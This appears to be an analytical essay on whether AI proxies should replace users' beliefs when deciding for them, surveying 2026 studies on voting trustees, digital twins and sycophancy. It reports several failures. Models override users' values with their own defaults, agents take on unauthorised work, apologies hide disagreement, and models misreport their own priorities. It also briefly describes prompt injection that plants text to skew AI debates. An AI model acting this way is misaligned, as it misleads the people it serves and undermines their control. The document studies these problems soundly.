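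GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, including 39 Democrats and 36 Republicans. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on 15 policies on each person's behalf. Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or admitting more immigrants. Experts largely agree on the other five: they favour limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, fluoridating water and requiring vaccination for school.

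As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how good each outcome, the proposal passing or failing, would be for that person, once for the near future and once for the distant future. A formula combined these ratings into a weighted total for each outcome, and the trustee's vote went to the outcome with the higher total.

In one example, Claude voted on universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, it predicted that she would vote no. As a trustee, it scored passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. Nobody asked Maria how much weight she gives the short term relative to the long term. With equal weights, both options average 62.5, so the trustee's vote is yes if the long term counts for more and no if it counts for less.

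Fulay and colleagues also asked each model what it would support with no voter in mind, which they call its default stance. On contested policies the defaults were more often liberal than conservative, and trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted with them more often. The share of votes that agreed with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and by 13 and 11 points for the two smaller models. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On the consensus issues, votes mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for carbon limits, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

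Some voters' votes changed much more than others'. The table shows how often their votes on contested policies agreed with the model's default.

| Voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points with the delegates to 24 with the trustees. On the consensus issues, agreement with the experts rose most for Republicans, from 68% to 87%, and for poorer voters, from 79% to 88%.

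These results don't distinguish good judgment from a trustee drifting towards its own opinions. The models' defaults nearly always matched the experts on the consensus issues, so drift alone would have produced both results. A defender of trustees could argue that the models got both kinds of issue right, and poorer people may indeed gain from a state pension. But a test of judgment would need issues on which the model's default is wrong and the evidence shows it.

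Some of the trustees' scores were also inconsistent. Fulay and colleagues worded every proposal in two opposite ways. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of everyone, and to ban it on behalf of 97% of the same people. It also voted both to raise tariffs and to keep them low. Claude Haiku voted for the food ban on behalf of 86% of people and for allowing the food on behalf of all of them. The larger models were more consistent. On immigration, GPT-4o voted for an increase on behalf of 98% of people and for a reduction on behalf of only 7%, so the immigration result is probably not just an effect of the wording, at least for that model.

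A more basic limit is that the voters don't exist, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. Developers have also since replaced all four models. The larger model from each company showed a bigger difference between the two roles than the smaller one did. That is some reason to think newer models might show a difference too, but it's based on only two pairs of models.

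The main problem for belief replacement is that the trustees changed people's values along with their beliefs. Margaret, another of the imaginary voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension 85 and 90 and its rejection 50 and 40 because she needs the money. This doesn't correct a factual mistake, since Margaret may know exactly what the pension would do for her and still think that people should save for themselves. Because the trustee was instructed to estimate how much she would benefit, it mostly left out her principles, and its apparent estimate included a value judgment.

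### Changing only the probabilities

In a cleaner test, real people would state how good or bad each outcome would be for them and how likely they think it is. The AI would supply its own figures for both, and the researchers would calculate the decision from every combination of the person's and the AI's figures.

Ana's private wall, which costs her 10 units, shows why they need all four. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a flood at 25% and also decides that a flood would cost her 300 units rather than the 100 she says it would.

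| | Ana's probability (5%) | The AI's probability (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own loss (100) | Expected loss 5, no wall | Expected loss 25, wall |
| The AI's figure for her loss (300) | Expected loss 15, wall | Expected loss 75, wall |

Belief replacement is the top right cell. Fulay and colleagues' trustees correspond to the bottom right cell. Either the new probability or the new loss would have been enough to produce their votes, so we can't tell from the votes which one was responsible. After the calculation, the researchers would tell Ana the AI's estimate and ask whether she accepts the wall.

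Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closer to this design by supplying probabilities and values separately. They gave language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, medical cases such as patients who might have heart disease or diabetes. Each model stated the probability of illness and separately chose to call the patient ill, call the patient healthy or defer the decision. The researchers used many such choices to infer how much weight the model seemed to give to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then put either the true probability or a set of these weights into the prompt to see what changed.

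When the prompt gave the models a better probability, their implied costs changed a lot, and they acted as though deferring had a higher cost. A model that kept its beliefs and values separate would have kept the same implied costs. Suppose a missed illness costs 9, a false alarm costs 1, and the chance of illness is 20%. Calling the patient ill then has an expected cost of 0.8, and calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of 1.8. A model that acts as though deferring costs 0.1 will defer. If it reads "20%" in the prompt and starts acting as though deferring costs 1, it will call the patient ill, even if it already believed the chance was 20%. The implied costs also changed when the number in the prompt was the model's own earlier estimate.

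This made the effect of better information hard to predict. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model should gain if only its probabilities improved. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 when the prediction also allowed for the shift in costs.

Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. Their implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with the most reasoning and 25% for GPT-5 with the least. The models' descriptions of their own priorities were also inaccurate. For GPT-5 with the most reasoning, the costs it reported using matched 58% of its decisions, while the costs inferred from its behaviour matched about 75%.

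The costs in this study were benchmarks that the researchers chose, not the values of real patients, and it covers only a few medical tasks. It still suggests a practical precaution, which is to have ordinary software multiply Ana's utilities by the model's probability. The river example has assumed that the AI does this multiplication, but a language model that reads both in a prompt and then announces a decision may be doing something else. Using separate software would at least keep the model's probability from changing Ana's utilities.

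An AI that decides for people still needs to learn their utilities. The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) let people communicate their preferences to an AI agent by stating them or by making choices. For about three-quarters of people, choices worked at least as well as statements. Many then delegated to the agent that was worse for them. Their expectations were often wrong, but they weren't careless, since 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

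This poses a problem for belief replacement. People's choices may predict what they will choose next better than their statements do, but choices mix beliefs with values, as the different readings of Ana showed. Statements can separate beliefs from values but seem to be less accurate predictors for most people.

### Proxies that only copy

Most research on AI voting proxies aims to build delegates. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), studies "digital twins", models that learn a citizen's political preferences and could then take part in decisions for them. The data come from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

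Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models did better than a rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to the choices of a sample of citizens also gave a better estimate of what the participants as a whole wanted than the sample alone.

A twin like this succeeds when it makes the choice the person would have made, so it copies any mistaken beliefs behind that choice. For example, a perfect twin of Ana would refuse the barrier.

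The thesis also examines prompt injection, in which someone plants text that steers a model when the model reads it. An attacker could use this to make one opinion seem more popular in a debate between AI systems, or to suppress another. If an AI replaced people's beliefs with its own, an attacker who lowered its flood estimate from 25% to 10% would change the decision for the whole riverbank without having to persuade anyone who lives there.

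Even proxies meant to copy people may drift towards the model's own views. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then can join debates by itself and write an opinion from those notes. If the user sends it to a particular debate, it first interviews them on that topic.

Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Average similarity in meaning was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

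The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Low and colleagues think the pattern suggests that a model uses its own opinion in place of what it knows about the user. If so, a designer who has promised people a delegate may be giving them something closer to a trustee without anyone having chosen it.

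Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them an action that might misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had revised one, perhaps because the others were satisfied. Correcting an agent's notes doesn't fix what it has already said in other debates.

People may also look less closely at an agent they helped to make. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a study in which participants personalised agents to represent their views on home energy use. Several said it was important that the agent serve their interests rather than those of, for example, an energy supplier. The process made the agent appear to do this, but the training data and the developer's choices still shaped its responses in ways no single user could see.

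### Filling in preferences that people haven't given

Belief replacement accepts the values people state, but they may not have stated enough to settle a decision. Suppose Ana has ranked four things the village could pay for, with the barrier first, then a school roof, a bus and street lights. She now has to choose between the barrier with the lights and the roof with the bus. Her ranking doesn't settle this, because the first pair contains both her favourite and her least favourite. The answer depends on how much more she wants one thing than the next, which she hasn't said.

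*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model on questions about preferences given in the prompt. Some questions had an answer that followed from those preferences, and for others the right response was that the answer couldn't be determined. The models did much worse on the second kind and, in several settings, almost never got it right.

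When comparing bundles, all four models nearly always chose the one with the single most preferred item, even if it had only that item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. For Ana, they would pick the barrier with the lights and present it as what she wants.

The models also made opposite mistakes on questions that gave only a list of comparisons, where they had to check whether a chain of comparisons connected two options. Claude and Gemini tended to give an answer when no chain existed, while GPT-5.2 and the open model tended to stop too early and call options incomparable when a chain did exist. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini identify the cases with no chain, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the question had a definite one.

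The prompts used tidy ranked lists. Real conversations are much messier, so a model would have more gaps to fill and fewer signs that it was filling them. If the AI invented part of Ana's utility function, she would have trouble finding out, because the AI would describe the decision as her values combined with its facts. The AI could avoid this by asking her one more question.

### When a user has the facts wrong

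Everyday assistants don't usually decide for people, but their users constantly express mistaken beliefs. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models respond to such beliefs, the newest of them from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus. In each of 500 tests, a simulated user sent a paragraph of information that contained one false claim and no particular request. Another model scored the reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

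The average score was 39.6%, and xAI's models scored highest, at 50.6%. These scores measure the quality of the replies, not the share of errors corrected. Models from the other developers typically neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it as true. The user can't tell whether such a model noticed the mistake and worked around it, in which case it replaced their belief without telling them, or missed the mistake and may rely on it later.

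A companion test measured respect for people's values. The simulated user cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between it and an ordinary benefit like money. A good reply accepted the odd value and helped the user act on it. An AI that replaces people's factual beliefs with its own needs to do well on both tests, because it has to correct the facts and leave the values alone. Meta's and xAI's models scored highest on the values test, with 56.2% and 52.0%, and Anthropic's scored lowest, with 25.1%. Sturgeon and colleagues don't want the scores read as a ranking, and the values in the test were deliberately strange. But the results suggest that an assistant can support its users in other ways and still steer them towards what most people would want.

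An agent that carries out tasks can fail by trusting the user's beliefs. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a type of failure in which a user describes the state of a device loosely and the agent accepts the description, although it has a diagnostic tool that would show the true state. Few people would call it paternalism to run the diagnostic, because the user wants the device to work, as in the case of the plumber and the leak.

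*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes among agents' failures deferring to a user's premise against the evidence, taking on unauthorised work, and breaking explicit instructions about how to proceed. An agent can avoid all three by using its own view of the facts, saying that it is doing so, and staying within the job it was given, which is a much smaller step than building a barrier over two people's objections.

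Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had just challenged an answer. The challenges came from templates, such as "That's completely false", and gave no evidence. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so the models usually had good reason to stand by them.

Across all tasks, the models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim less than 1% of the time, while a small DeepSeek model did so 40% of the time.

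Their tone was a poor guide to whether they had changed their position. They apologised to the user, praised them or agreed with them in 85% of replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the original claim. If Ana tells an AI that its flood estimate is nonsense and it apologises warmly, she may think it has accepted her estimate of 5%, though it may still be planning with 25%. If it acts on its own estimate, its politeness hides the disagreement she would need to know about to object.

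When the task was to give advice, the most effective challenge was telling the model it had no right to advise. This lowered the share of replies that kept the claim by 6.7 percentage points, about twice as much as objecting that the advice contradicted accepted knowledge. Asking for evidence made models more likely to keep the claim.

This seems to confuse being right with being in charge, which Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. If Ana says the AI has no right to decide about her wall, it can agree and leave the wall alone, but it has no reason to change its estimate of the river.

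An assistant can do harm by giving way to users on the facts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude while keeping them private. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and some users then acted on conspiracy theories it had endorsed.

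Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion higher approval than average. Developers train assistants partly on what people approve of, so the training may teach a model to leave comfortable false beliefs uncorrected.

Sharma and colleagues treat facts and values differently, much as belief replacement does. By their definition, people lose power over their situation when their beliefs are inaccurate, so correcting a false belief restores some of that power. But an AI risks disempowering people when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, or acts for them in ways that don't fit their values, even if the aim is to help. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

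### Developers' rules

Companies also publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour the company intends, including meeting the needs of users and developers and not causing serious harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to make faithfulness to human intent its foundation. The revised Spec treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they intend.

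Under rules like these, an AI that Ana has told not to build her wall doesn't build it, however sure it is about the river. The rules stop the AI from replacing her beliefs with its own when that would override a clear refusal, but they allow it in many other cases. Suppose Ana asks the AI to protect her house as cheaply as it can, and mentions that the river hardly ever floods. The AI can follow her instruction without adopting her belief. Before it spends her money, it should probably tell her that it puts the chance of a flood at 25%.

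OpenAI's stated reason is about morality, and it doesn't obviously apply to facts, where people can sometimes check whether a model is right. Still, a company whose model supplied the probabilities for everybody's decisions would have a lot of influence over what they did, even if it never influenced their values. A chain of command is also little help with the shared barrier if Ana, after hearing the estimate, tells the AI to build it and Ben tells it not to, because both are users and neither outranks the other.
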